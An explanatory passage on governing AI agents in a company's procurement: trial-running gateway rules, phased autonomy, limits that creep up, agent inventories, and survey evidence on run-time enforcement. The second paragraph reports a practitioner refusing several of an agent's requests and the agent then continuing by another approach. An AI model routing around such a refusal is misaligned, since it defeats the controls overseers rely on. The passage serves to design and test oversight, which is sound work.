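A trial run shows what a new rule would do before it can disrupt work. Suppose the company wants to hold any order that would bring its spending with one supplier above EUR 5,000 in 30 days. For a month, the gateway evaluates this rule and logs the result but enforces only the existing rules. Procurement staff then read the orders the new rule would have held. If it would have held 60 of 400 orders, 52 of them for routine supplies, staff can narrow the rule or plan for 60 more reviews a month.

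The agent is never refused during the trial, so the trial cannot show how it would respond to a refusal. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests and then saw it continue by another approach. After the trial, the company could therefore let the rule block orders in one department before extending it to the rest. Attacks are rare, so a quiet month is little evidence of how the rule handles them, and engineers should also test it with prepared attacks.

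A rule in trial mode doesn't block anything, so the old rules must stay in force until it does. This also applies when the new rule would be looser. If finance is considering raising a limit from EUR 5,000 to EUR 8,000, the gateway can keep holding orders above EUR 5,000 and log which ones the higher limit would let through. Someone should also set an end date and decide in advance what result would justify switching the rule on, or the trial may never end.

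The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. The procurement agent might at first only draft orders, and later submit those below EUR 500.

### Limits that creep up and agents nobody listed

Raising autonomy in phases works only if somebody decides on each phase. In the authority creep that Joshi and colleagues describe, "no one made the decision at all", in the words of an analysis they quote. Requiring a signature for every change does not fully solve this, because each signatory sees only a modest change from the last figure. Five increases of 10 per cent, for example, take a limit from EUR 5,000 to EUR 8,053. The policy should therefore record the original limit and send any change that takes the total increase above, say, 20 per cent back to the people who set that limit.

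Individual users also widen permissions. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

If an agent is missing from the company's inventory, no one has agreed on its limits. Mushahwar and Wagner advise companies to record each agent's permitted actions and the person accountable for it in the inventory. A spreadsheet is enough to start with. To find unregistered agents, the company can compare the inventory with its model providers' bills, the tokens its login server has issued and the network's records of connections to model providers. An agent built into purchased software may not appear in any of these, so the company also has to ask its vendors. Microsoft combines its internal inventory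 with activity logging and lifecycle management. Lifecycle management matters because employees' agents may keep running after they leave the company.

Staff can also forget why a control exists. The head of procurement might inherit a rule that holds every order to one supplier for approval, without knowing whether it was added after a fraud or a dispute over a late delivery. Nobody dares to delete it, so reviewers keep spending time on the orders it holds. If gateway rules were labelled with the identifier of the requirement they serve, GRC staff could list the rules that lack one and find out what they are for. Those rules should stay on until staff know their purpose.

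### How many companies enforce their rules at run time

Surveys offer little evidence on this question. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of large-company leaders by KPMG, which sells audit and advisory services. Of the leaders surveyed, 75 per cent named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. Kaptein and colleagues give no sample size, and the figure measures what leaders consider important, not what their systems can block.

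Mushahwar and Wagner believe that most organisations would struggle to explain how an AI system produced a particular decision. They base this on their legal practice and on visits to trade fairs. At a stand advertising "Responsible AI", they asked how the product enforced its data-handling policies, and the representative showed them a PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins.

In Anthropic's usage data, which come closer to a measurement, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. But the figure covers one product for programmers and counts sessions rather than companies. Some of those sessions may also run in a sandbox, where the prompts would add little protection. A more useful survey would collect from each company the log entry for the last action its gateway refused.
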